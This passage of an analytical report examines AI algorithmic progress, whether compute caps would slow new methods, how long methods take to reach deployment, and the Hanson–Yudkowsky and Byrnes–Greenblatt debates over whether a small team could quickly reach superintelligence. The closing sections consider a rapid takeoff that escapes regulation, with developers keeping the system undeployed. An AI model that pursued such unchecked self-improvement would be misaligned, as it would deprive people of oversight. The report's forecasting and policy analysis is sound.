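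The main weakness of this analysis is how far it extrapolates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM runs used less than $10^{17}$ FLOP, so the projections extend about five orders of magnitude beyond them. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the error at $10^{16}$ FLOP held at its measured value. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain, so the general pattern seems more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

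### When a group can test only small models

A small group could recognise the transformer's advantage fairly easily because it already performed better in small models. Gundlach and colleagues needed only eight GPUs and three days for their final experiments measuring its steeper improvement with scale. It is much harder to recognise a promising method that performs worse in small models.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues tested several methods on versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They expressed each result as a ratio, where a value below one meant that the method needed more compute than the unmodified model.

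| Method | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each token attends to only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (heads share keys and values) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position embeddings (a way to encode word order) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization (keeps each layer's numbers in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |

A group that could afford only the smaller model would reasonably have abandoned the first two methods and would have overestimated the other two. Google later used one of the first two, multi-query attention, in its large model PaLM. The method's main advantage is faster text generation, which this test did not measure. The test also compared only two model sizes, too few to establish a trend, and the researchers stopped training well before the models had finished learning.

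The opposite mistake also happens in large laboratories. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Testing a method at several scales makes both mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out. A small group may therefore discover an important method and still depend on a richer organisation to show its importance, as happened with speech recognition.

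Improving the training data may be a better opportunity for groups with little compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes experiments that combined model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP per run. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The comparison started from a transformer, so it excludes the largest architectural gain. The experimenters expect carefully selecting text to matter less in large models, which have the capacity to learn from worse text. The savings from data could therefore shrink in the models that matter most commercially.

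### Would a cap on compute stop new methods?

Some proposals for AI regulation would cap the compute that a company or researcher may use, so that nobody can train a dangerous system. Better methods weaken such a cap over time, because they let people build more capable systems with the same compute. Barnett compiled the catalogue to see whether a cap would also prevent people from discovering those methods. About half of the innovations would have been possible under either a cap at GPT-2's training compute or a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically, and that governments would need to add other measures, such as legal restrictions. By the same reasoning, American export controls on chips are unlikely to stop rival countries from finding new methods.

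The figure of one half depends heavily on older work. None of the eight innovations from 2024 used less than $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and the catalogue has no hardware figures for any of them. If the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation with non-negligible compute would take $10^{24}$ FLOP, and the median hardware would be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett accepts that caps at those levels might then slow progress. That forecast assumes researchers would keep using compute as freely as before, but a cap would give them good reason to use it more sparingly.

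Barnett also counted every innovation equally, though a few matter far more than the rest. Under a cap at GPT-2's compute, Google could still have discovered the transformer, but nobody could have trained the larger models where it saves the most compute. DeepMind could not have run the Chinchilla study as it did. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think that limits on compute might slow progress substantially. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly concludes that a firm cap on training runs would hold for longer than people had assumed, which would reduce the need to ban research as well. If training runs keep growing, however, suppressing new methods becomes less promising, because a method with a thousandfold advantage is hard to miss even when someone implements it badly.

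These arguments assume that future methods will resemble past ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers an extreme model in which capability $C$ depends on the quality of methods $A$ and on training compute $T$:

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

With $A = 100$ and $T = 10$, capability is 100, and improving $A$ to 1,000 changes nothing until compute also increases. A cap on compute would then be very effective. But the same paper suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected to have more compute every year. Under a cap, they would look for methods that help small models, and might find more of them than one would expect from the record.

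There is little evidence about how well that search would go, because the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year during the period these studies cover. DeepSeek, which has worked under export controls, comes closest to a test. It found efficient methods, but it had thousands of times the transformer team's compute for testing them.

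## How long does a method take to get from discovery to use?

A small team may be able to invent a method with modest computing power, but the method can then take years to reach anyone outside research. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish three successive stages: invention, the development of new methods; innovation, the development of products that use them; and diffusion, the spread of those products through the economy. The time from discovery to deployment includes very little of the diffusion stage.

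In ten cases since 2009, the gap ranged from seven months to more than seven years.

| Method | First paper | Convincing demonstration | First large use | Gap | Gap with another date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks for speech | Dec 2009 | Aug 2011, Switchboard | Aug 2012, Android | 2 years 8 months | Over 20 years from the first neural recognisers |
| Convolutional networks for photo search | Oct 2012, AlexNet | The same | May 2013, Google | 7 months | 24 years from LeCun's 1989 network |
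| Neural translation | Sept 2014 | 2015, translation competition | Sept 2016, Google Translate | 2 years | 3 years from a less successful 2013 system |
| Transformer in search | June 2017 | Oct 2018, BERT | Oct 2019, Google Search | 2 years 4 months | 1 year from BERT |
| Transformer in a chatbot | June 2017 | June 2020, GPT-3 | Nov 2022, ChatGPT | 5 years 5 months | 3 years if GPT-3 counts as the product |
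| Diffusion models | March 2015 | June 2020 | Aug 2022, Stable Diffusion | 7 years 5 months | 2 years 2 months from the 2020 paper |
| Learning from human feedback | June 2017 | Sept 2020, summaries | Jan 2022, OpenAI's paid service | 4 years 7 months | 5 years 5 months to ChatGPT |
| Rotary position embedding | Feb 2021 | June 2021, GPT-J | April 2022, PaLM | 1 year 2 months | 3 years 2 months to Llama 3 |
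| FlashAttention | May 2022 | The same | Feb 2023, first Llama (in part) | 9 months | 1 year 11 months to Llama 3 |
| Muon | Dec 2024 | Feb 2025, Moonlight | July 2025, Kimi K2 | 7 months | 9 months from the first posted results |

The starting date matters most for revived methods. Vanhoucke traces neural speech recognition to the late 1980s and describes what followed as a "20-year dry-spell". But those early networks lacked the depth that made later ones successful, so 2009 seems the better starting date.

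The choice of end date most affects the measured gap between discovery and use when a method has many uses. Google's voice search switched from Gaussian mixtures to deep networks in 2012 (Sak, Senior and colleagues, 2015, *Google voice search*), but its voicemail transcription still used Gaussian mixtures until 2015 (Beaufays, 2015, *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription*). Using the voicemail date instead of the voice search date would double the gap to about five and a half years.

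All ten methods in the table also succeeded, so it can't be used to estimate how long a new method is likely to wait for wide use. Capsule networks, published in 2017, have no gap to measure because they never came into wide use.

### Engineering

Google launched its photo search so soon after AlexNet because it already had most of what it needed. *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013) describes how the company used its existing software to train similar networks, which had twice the average precision of the other approaches it had tried. Google bought the rights to the Toronto group's technology and launched the product "in just a little over six months".

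The engineers still had to build a new training set. They began with about 2,000 labels that people often gave their own photos, collected 5,000 images per label, and kept the 1,100 labels that the network recognised most reliably. The images came from the web, where a picture of a flower is often a carefully composed close-up. Personal photos are messier, but the network still worked on them. Otherwise, the team would have needed a large collection of labelled personal photos, and the method would have taken longer to come into use.

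Neural translation needed more work before it could be used. Le and Schuster (2016) write in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* that earlier neural systems were too slow and inaccurate for Google Translate. Google's system split rare words into pieces, as the Edinburgh group's did. For speed, it did most of its arithmetic with 8-bit whole numbers on Google's own chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Translating about 6,000 test sentences took 3,028 seconds on a GPU, 1,322 on ordinary processors and 384 on a TPU, with no loss of quality. This suggests that a chip suited to training is not always the best one for running the finished product. The GPU was slowest partly because the search for the best sentence kept moving data between it and the rest of the machine.

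On 27 September 2016 Google switched all its Chinese-to-English translations, about 18 million a day, to the new system. Le and Schuster report that it reduced errors by 55% to 85% on several major language pairs. These figures don't come from counting wrong words. Bilingual raters scored translations from 0 to 6, and the reduction is the share of the distance between the old system and human translators that the new system covered. For Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the reduction was

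$$\frac{4.26 - 3.69}{4.64 - 3.69} = 60\%.$$

The sentences came from Wikipedia and news sites. The system still sometimes dropped words or got names wrong, and Chinese to English was only one of more than 10,000 language pairs that Google offered.

Components usually take less engineering because developers can leave the rest of the model unchanged. FlashAttention doesn't change the model's results, but rotary position embedding does. It rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the word's position, so their dot product depends on how far apart the two words are. Barnett dates the method to February 2021, and Google used it in its large model PaLM 14 months later.

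Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in a blog post in December 2024, replaces the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. Gradients are the derivatives that backpropagation computes. For a matrix of weights $W$ with gradient $G_t$ at step $t$, Muon computes

$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad M_t = U \Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\, U V^{\top}$$

where $\mu$ sets how much earlier gradients still count and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The second equation splits the accumulated gradient into separate directions, with their strengths in $\Sigma$. A few directions are usually far stronger than the rest, and an ordinary update would mostly follow them. Leaving out $\Sigma$ gives all directions equal strength. The exact split is slow to compute, so Muon approximates $UV^{\top}$ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly.

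Jordan's group had shown that Muon trained small models unusually fast. Researchers at Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, found that larger models needed two adjustments: shrinking the weights slightly at every step, and matching the size of each update to the shape of its matrix. With these changes, Muon matched the performance of AdamW, the standard optimizer, with about half the compute. While developing Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, the company found that some attention scores grew out of control, so it added a rule that shrinks the query and key weights whenever a score exceeds a limit. This work took seven months, which is quick for an idea from a blog post, but Moonshot had to pay for the large-scale tests.

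### Scaling

Google Search was using the transformer long before ChatGPT was released. *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here's How* (Abril, 2019) reports that Google announced on 25 October 2019 that it would use BERT, a transformer model, to rank search results. Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* gives the example of a Brazilian traveller asking about a visa for the United States. The previous system had overlooked the word "to" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil. Google expected BERT to help with one in ten English-language searches in the United States. Some of the models needed so much computing power that Google used TPUs to serve search results for the first time.

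A general chatbot needed a much larger model than the 2017 transformer, whose large version had 213 million parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion and took more than 10,000 times as much compute to train. In the three years between the two models, besides getting bigger computers, researchers had to discover that a transformer trained on ordinary text could learn many tasks, and to write software that could train a model too large for one chip. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of transformers*, NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019 by splitting it eight ways and using 512 GPUs in total.

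OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, 29 months before it released ChatGPT. The transformer was arguably already a product by then, although GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so a user who typed a question might get a list of similar questions instead of an answer.

### Missing data

OpenAI dealt with this problem mainly through learning from human feedback, a method that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published on the same day in June 2017 as the transformer. In their experiments, people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the better one. A network called a reward model learned to give each clip a score $r$ that predicted these choices:

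$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trained a second network to get high scores. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would have been very hard to specify in a formula.

The method is just as useful for language, where no formula defines a good answer either. But in 2017 no language model was good enough to make human comparisons of its answers worthwhile, and nobody had collected them. OpenAI first got convincing results in 2020, with summaries of online posts. To train a model to follow general instructions, it then hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank the model's attempts. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this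 way to those from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Applying the method to the full-size GPT-3 took less than 2% of the compute used to train it originally. OpenAI made these models the default in its paid service in January 2022 and released ChatGPT ten months later.

Diffusion models, which generate images, waited longer. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley introduced them in 2015. In the form that later became standard, training mixes a picture $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

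$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - a_t}\; \epsilon,$$

where $a_t$ falls from nearly one to nearly zero as $t$ increases. The network sees the noisy picture $x_t$ and learns to predict $\epsilon$. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time.

For five years few people worked on diffusion, because a rival method, in which one network learns to fool another, made sharper pictures faster. In June 2020, three researchers at Berkeley improved the network, simplified the training, and showed that diffusion could match the rival's quality. The delay looks more like neglect than a lack of resources, since a university group could run the 2020 experiments.

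Progress over the following two years depended more on data and computing requirements. A model needs captioned pictures to learn to draw what a user asks for, and LAION, a non-profit group, released links to more than five billion of them in March 2022. University researchers in Germany had meanwhile reduced the computation needed by running the diffusion process on a compressed version of each image. Stable Diffusion, released that August, combined this method with LAION's data and could run on a consumer graphics card.

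### Corporate caution

In 2021 Google had LaMDA, a chatbot based on the transformer, but did not release it to the public. Noam Shazeer, who helped build it, left the company "in frustration" (Fortune, 2026). In November 2022 Zoubin Ghahramani, then a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that letting people produce text and images in bulk without controls would not be responsible. ChatGPT came out four weeks later (Fortune, 2023). At a staff meeting that December, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, replied that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation (Entrepreneur).

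Jakob Uszkoreit, who had proposed replacing recurrence with attention, gave a similar explanation in an interview carried by NBC Connecticut. He thought Google had perhaps not been able to be "as daring" as a much smaller company in applying transformers to new kinds of products, and that people might be grateful for this because so many rely on Google every day. He said Google and others had used transformers in products long before ChatGPT, with much less fanfare.

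Google was therefore cautious about chatbots as a product, not about the method. When BERT misreads a query, the user gets a poor list of other people's pages, whereas a chatbot's false statement comes from Google itself. Bureaucracy may also have slowed Google down. Advisor Perspectives (2023) reports former employees' complaints that new ideas needed approval from several layers of management. It also compares an estimated 7,133 people working on AI at Google with about 150 AI researchers at OpenAI.

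The delay caused by Google's caution is hard to estimate. If Google had released LaMDA when it announced it in May 2021, a public chatbot would have arrived just under four years after the transformer, so caution added at most about a year and a half. The delay was probably shorter, because LaMDA might have needed much of that time to become reliable enough for people to want it.

### Slow uptake by users

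Even after a method reaches a finished product, it can take a long time to change how people work. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to raise factories' productivity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the organisation of work around it. They accept that people tried chatbots quickly, but distinguish trying a tool from relying on it. In one survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown in the two years since, but a count of users still doesn't measure how much they rely on the tool.

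Brooks gives longer timescales in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. By his estimate, research ideas take 10 to 20 years to become solid laboratory demonstrations. Software then typically needs 20 years or more to spread widely, hardware takes even longer, and reshaping the economy takes over 50 years. His software example is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Linux, a free relative of Unix, dates from 1991. Most servers and billions of phones now run on Linux, but Microsoft did not embrace it until 2012.

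Google's launches were much faster than this because users didn't have to do anything differently. People who searched for a photo or translated a Chinese sentence kept using the same website while Google changed the program behind it. ChatGPT was a new product, yet it reached an estimated 100 million users in two months, which is hard to reconcile with a 20-year rule for software. Brooks's rule is more plausible for businesses that must reorganise their work before they can benefit from a new tool, and for machines that have to operate in the physical world.

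### Is the gap shrinking?

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that if AI needed a new paradigm to match human abilities, the new method could become useful sooner than the transformer did. The transformer took about five years, but he says most of that time "was spent scaling up, and we've already scaled up". Because the data centres now exist, any leading laboratory willing to bet on a method invented in 2030 could quickly train a very large model with it.

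The dates support this only in part. Scaling up to GPT-3 took 36 of the 65 months between the transformer paper and ChatGPT, and even that period included a good deal of research. In the other 29 months, OpenAI collected human judgements and learned to use them. A new method might not have to repeat that work either, since laboratories now know how to turn a raw model into an assistant. But it could run into an unforeseen problem of its own, as the transformer did.

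Recent gaps are bound to look short, so Muon's seven months and FlashAttention's nine don't establish that the gap has shrunk. Suppose that gaps of one to eight whole years had always been equally common. The average would be 4.5 years. Among methods published in 2024, however, only those with gaps of one or two years could be in use by 2026, and their average would be 1.5 years. The slower methods would not be in use yet, and might be as little known as diffusion models were in 2017.

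Adam, the rule from which AdamW derives, appeared in December 2014, and Google's translation system was using it by September 2016. That gap is at most 21 months, compared with seven for Muon, a similar method. Components may therefore be reaching large models faster than they used to, but this is only one comparison, and Adam may have been used in other products earlier. None of the recent, quickly adopted methods replaced the transformer or changed what a model learns from.

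A new architecture can use the existing data centres only if it runs well on their chips. In an interview with the investment firm a16z, Uszkoreit recalls that recurrent networks were so slow that Google never, to his knowledge, trained its first neural translation system on all the sentence pairs it had collected for the phrase-based system. On some problems from Google's search engine, much simpler networks trained ten to a hundred times faster, and with more data they gave better results. This experience led his team to the transformer. A method that runs as poorly on the chips as capsules did would have to wait for better software or new hardware.

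Collecting data could cause a longer delay. LLM developers found trillions of words already on the internet. Uszkoreit, who now runs a company that designs medicines, says that biology has no such supply and that most of the data will have to come from new experiments. These are slow and expensive, and their results vary with the day and the person doing them. In many fields, even a system that learns from its own experience could gain that experience only as fast as a laboratory or factory operates.

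Alexander also expects leading laboratories to avoid risky new methods for as long as LLMs keep improving, and to try the proposals "lying around" only if progress stops. If he is right, a method may be deployed soon after a laboratory decides to use it, but that decision could come very long after publication. A good alternative to the transformer published in 2027, for example, might go unused for years before a laboratory needed it. If one eventually did, and the method suited existing chips and text, it could plausibly be in a chatbot within a year.

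Uses in the physical world have their own delays. In 1987 Brooks first saw a talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars. Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's traffic. A better method might improve the driving, but the company would still have to build cars, satisfy regulators and maintain a fleet.

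Similarly, a drug designed in an afternoon still has to go through years of trials. Testing a system in use can also show that it doesn't work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Such checks protect people only if they come before the harm, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks a new method could lead to superintelligence before anyone had deployed it.

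## Could a small team reach superintelligence with a new method?

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began arguing on a blog about whether a single project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. They continued in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky used "foom" to describe an AI improving its own design, getting better at improving it, and becoming far smarter than anything else within weeks or even hours.

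Yudkowsky's main evidence was the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, but only humans do science, so he thought a modest change in design could make an enormous difference. He expected the first AI to cross a similar threshold to be a one-off prototype from a single research project. He also thought hardware mattered little, and estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a person's.

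Hanson answered with the case of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools for building tools. His team developed the mouse and hypertext and demonstrated both in 1968, along with videoconferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. A team in a basement lacks that community, so it would need some other huge advantage.

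Hanson allowed one exception, a human brain scanned and run as a program. It would be useless until the last errors in the copy were fixed, and then it would work as well as a person. If computing were cheap by then, whoever finished first could run a great many copies. He thought this combination fairly unlikely.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares the predictions Yudkowsky and Hanson made in their debate with what had happened about 15 years later. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, which Hanson had considered promising. Hanson was right that AI designs would converge, letting improvements spread easily between projects, and that much of the progress would come from running old methods on more hardware. The essay gives Hanson a slight lead overall. A sudden advance could still happen later, but the evidence so far is against the idea that hardware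 hardly matters.

### Byrnes's version

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, revives the basement scenario without relying on self-improvement. His argument has four premises:

1. There is an undiscovered way of learning that is far more powerful than LLMs.
2. LLMs will not reach superintelligence, however much developers extend them.
3. Training the new kind of AI to human level will take something like one consumer graphics chip.
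4. Once the new method does anything impressive, it will be 0 to 30 person-years of research away from superintelligence.

He offers the numbers as guesses. Most of the objections to them draw on a general argument by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI first, and that version will already transform the world. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, applied this reasoning to Byrnes's premises in comments under the post.

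### A much more powerful method exists

Byrnes cites the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, as proof that such a method exists. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he regards it as more or less one learning procedure that starts out knowing nothing. The genome is too small to hold a very complicated procedure. Evolution also had little time to change the brain after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. A person learns to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot within hours, without anyone having to do a research project first.

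If a better method existed, one might expect someone to have found it by now, given the money at stake. Byrnes concedes that very profitable inventions rarely arrive many years after they become possible, though he gives a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin.

The brain shows that some procedure can do what people do, but not how hard that procedure is to find. Greenblatt notes that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, which took many years of research to find. Another commenter argues that evolution only keeps changes that help immediately, so the brain's method must have developed through a series of useful steps. The method might consist of 20 separate innovations, and a team that had found half of them would have an AI that was weaker or very expensive to run.

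Byrnes answers that an incomplete version probably wouldn't do anything LLMs can't already do, so few people would notice it until it was nearly finished. A third commenter compares this with copying a steam engine. Engineers developed the modern engine through a series of cruder working engines, but someone who copies its parts one at a time may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. This is a fair reply if researchers find the new method by copying the brain, but inferior working versions seem much more likely if they find it by trial and error, as they did with the transformer.

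### LLMs will not get there first

Byrnes doesn't defend his second premise in the post, and says we will find out quite soon. His test for real general intelligence is whether an AI could found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. Greenblatt put the chance that LLMs would be the main route to fully automated AI research at about 65%, assuming general human-level AI arrives before 2035. He guessed 30% for superintelligence, with less confidence.

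Greenblatt adds that his disagreement with Byrnes doesn't depend much on these figures. Even if a new method is necessary, developers could combine an early version of it with an LLM, and progress would continue from the existing trend instead of starting from nothing.

Byrnes thinks the two would combine badly because LLMs learn mainly by imitation. An LLM that sees a sentence in a certain context during training becomes more likely to produce it in that context. A person who hears a sentence she doesn't understand asks what it means, and a device in her head that made her repeat it would probably hinder her. Children can also develop language without anyone to imitate. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created a new sign language.

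Greenblatt replies that the brain's own procedure doesn't need to use imitation. Developers only need to find some way to benefit from human data, and they have a strong incentive to look for one. The history of AI supports him on this point, since researchers in both speech recognition and translation first combined neural networks with the older systems. A method that could not be combined with the established one at all would be unusual.

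### One graphics chip

Byrnes bases his estimate of compute on his views about what the brain calculates, which he sets out elsewhere. He expects training to take a thousandth of what GPT-4 needed, or about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. A single gaming GPU might need many months for this, so he assumes researchers would use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. The figures are roughly consistent. Ten H100s can do about $10^{16}$ operations per second, and at full speed they would take

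$$\frac{2 \times 10^{22}}{10^{16}} = 2 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 23 \text{ days}.$$

Greenblatt estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in a lifetime, which is 15 times Byrnes's figure. That much compute still cost only about $200,000 in 2025, and Greenblatt expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. Both men therefore think a small company could afford a method as efficient as the brain.

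They disagree about what happens before anyone has such a method. Greenblatt expects early versions to be perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain. Training one would take around $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, or 15 times as much as GPT-4, and only a large laboratory could pay for it. He therefore expects somebody with a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

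Recent experience gives Greenblatt some support. The transformer took few resources to invent, but Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over recurrent networks grew with compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that the most effective innovations in DeepSeek-V3 work best at large scale. Byrnes would reply that these findings concern one family of methods, and that the relation between compute and performance could be completely different for another. That is possible, but then no past results support his own figure either, and it rests entirely on his reading of neuroscience.

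### Thirty person-years

The scenario *AI 2027*, which several forecasters published in 2025, assumes millions of person-years of research (a person-year is one person's work for a year) between the first impressive systems and superintelligence. Byrnes expects 30 person-years or fewer, for several reasons.

He starts from a late point in the method's development. Because LLMs can already do so much, a new method won't attract attention until it can use language and do intellectual work that LLMs can't. By then, he thinks, its developers will have solved nearly every problem that could have stopped them. LLMs acquire human knowledge easily by imitation, but then have trouble going beyond it. A system that works everything out for itself reaches human level slowly, but nothing in particular stops it there. Its developers could give it more artificial neurons than a brain has, run it faster,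 or make copies that share what they learn. If they got stuck on a detail, they could look for the answer in some 100,000 papers on the brain.

Byrnes then challenges his critics to name a bottleneck that would allow impressive results but still keep the system short of superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Greenblatt suggests efficiency as the bottleneck, since closing a thousandfold gap with the brain would take a lot of research.

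How long that takes depends on whether methods usually improve through a long series of small discoveries. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that LLMs mostly didn't. Apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data, he thinks better learning procedures have saved less than a factor of ten in compute since 2018. As a check he uses nanochat, a small program that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73. OpenAI paid about $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might break down as

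$$6 \times 5 \times 2.5 \times 8 = 600,$$

where 6 is for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning procedures, 2.5 for programs that use the chips better, and 8 for better training text. Only the 5 represents the kind of progress that Greenblatt thinks would take a new method years. The 8 wouldn't apply to a method that doesn't depend on human text, and cheap training runs would let researchers try ideas much faster than LLM developers can.

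Byrnes says that he isn't an expert on training LLMs, and his breakdown is only one that fits the total. A more serious problem is that it leaves out learning from human feedback and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A commenter on the first version of the post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objected that these also count as gains in efficiency, because they let a small model match a much larger one trained without them. Byrnes lists both as important changes that can't be expressed as a saving in compute. But they made LLMs useful as assistants and good at mathematics, and they took years to develop. If a new method needed a similar stage between its first impressive results and superintelligence, 30 person-years would be far too few.

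### What AlphaGo Zero shows

Both sides appeal to AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind that learned the board game Go in 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had first studied human games, but this one received only the rules. Its neural network looks at a position and gives a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and a forecast $v$ of who will win. A search then tries out many continuations and arrives at better probabilities, $\pi_a$. After each game against itself, with result $z$, the program adjusts the network to reduce

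$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a .$$

The network learns to predict both the result and the moves the search ranked highest. A better network improves the next search, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. According to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*, it took 36 hours to overtake the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. DeepMind (2017) reported that it then won a match between the two by 100 games to 0. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives the older version an Elo rating of 3,739 and AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training, a rating of 5,185. On the Elo scale, a player who is $d$ points ahead wins with probability

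$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}},$$

so the older version could expect to win about one game in 4,000.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted this as evidence for his side. He argued that AlphaGo Zero played better without using centuries of human knowledge of Go. In two years, computers had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than all of them, without an AI that improves itself. He also stressed that the program used just four TPUs. According to Smithsonian's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, David Silver, who led the project, told a news agency that algorithms matter much more than computing power.

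But four TPUs is what the program needed to play, not what DeepMind needed to train it. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates the hardware for the three-day run from the number of games. At 211 moves per game and about 0.4 seconds per move, 4.9 million games in 259,200 seconds require

$$\frac{4{,}900{,}000 \times 211 \times 0.4}{259{,}200} \approx 1{,}595$$

machines with four TPUs each. That makes 6,380 TPUs, which would have cost about $3 million to rent. The cheap version came later. *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026) credits David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street with a 40-fold reduction in the compute needed to train a strong Go program from nothing, in a project called KataGo that dates from 2020. In Go, at least, a rich laboratory got there first and a small project made it cheap afterwards, which is the order Greenblatt expects.

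Byrnes instead uses AlphaGo Zero to argue that getting such a system to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, and that making it strongly superhuman then takes very little more. Greenblatt tried to estimate how much more compute that last step takes. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best. It gained about 1.9 standard deviations, measured against the spread of skill among human players, for a bit less than three times the compute. Timings within a single run can make progress look too fast, so he settled on two to four standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute. He puts a skilled player two standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman one 7.5 above it, and estimates that a program would need 30 to 300 times as much compute to cover the difference.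 He expects AI in general to improve more slowly around the level of the best humans, by about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase.

Whether that is a lot depends on the starting point. The table applies his rates to two starting points, assuming that every training run lasts equally long and that extra compute is the only source of improvement.

| Gain per tenfold compute | Extra compute needed | Chips, if a skilled human level took 10 | Chips, if it took 10,000 |
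|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 24 times | 240 | 240,000 |
| 2 standard deviations | 560 times | 5,600 | 5.6 million |
| 1.2 standard deviations | 38,000 times | 380,000 | 380 million |

If Byrnes is right that training needs little computing power, a laboratory could make the whole climb almost at once at the rates seen in Go. If the first version needs a large cluster, the same climb could take years of building data centres or finding better methods. His fourth premise therefore depends heavily on his third.

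Go is also a single game with a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games at no risk. Hanson's doubts are about much broader advances. He doesn't rule out a small team coming to dominate, but in *How Different AGI Software* he asks people who predict this to collect data on past software projects and show that some kinds of AI software improve in unusually large and general steps.

### From seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent

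If all four premises hold, the sudden advance follows fairly directly. Fifteen people can do 30 person-years of work in two years, and training runs of a few weeks would hardly slow them down. Byrnes therefore allows at most two years between the method seeming irrelevant and superintelligence. In the fastest case, a single training run could produce the first impressive result and a superintelligence in the same week. He doesn't count the earlier research, which could take decades.

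He also expects little or no deployment in that time. Developers would not need revenue to pay for a few chips, and an engineer could achieve more by improving the system than by turning it into a product. Even within the company, the system might only be tested.

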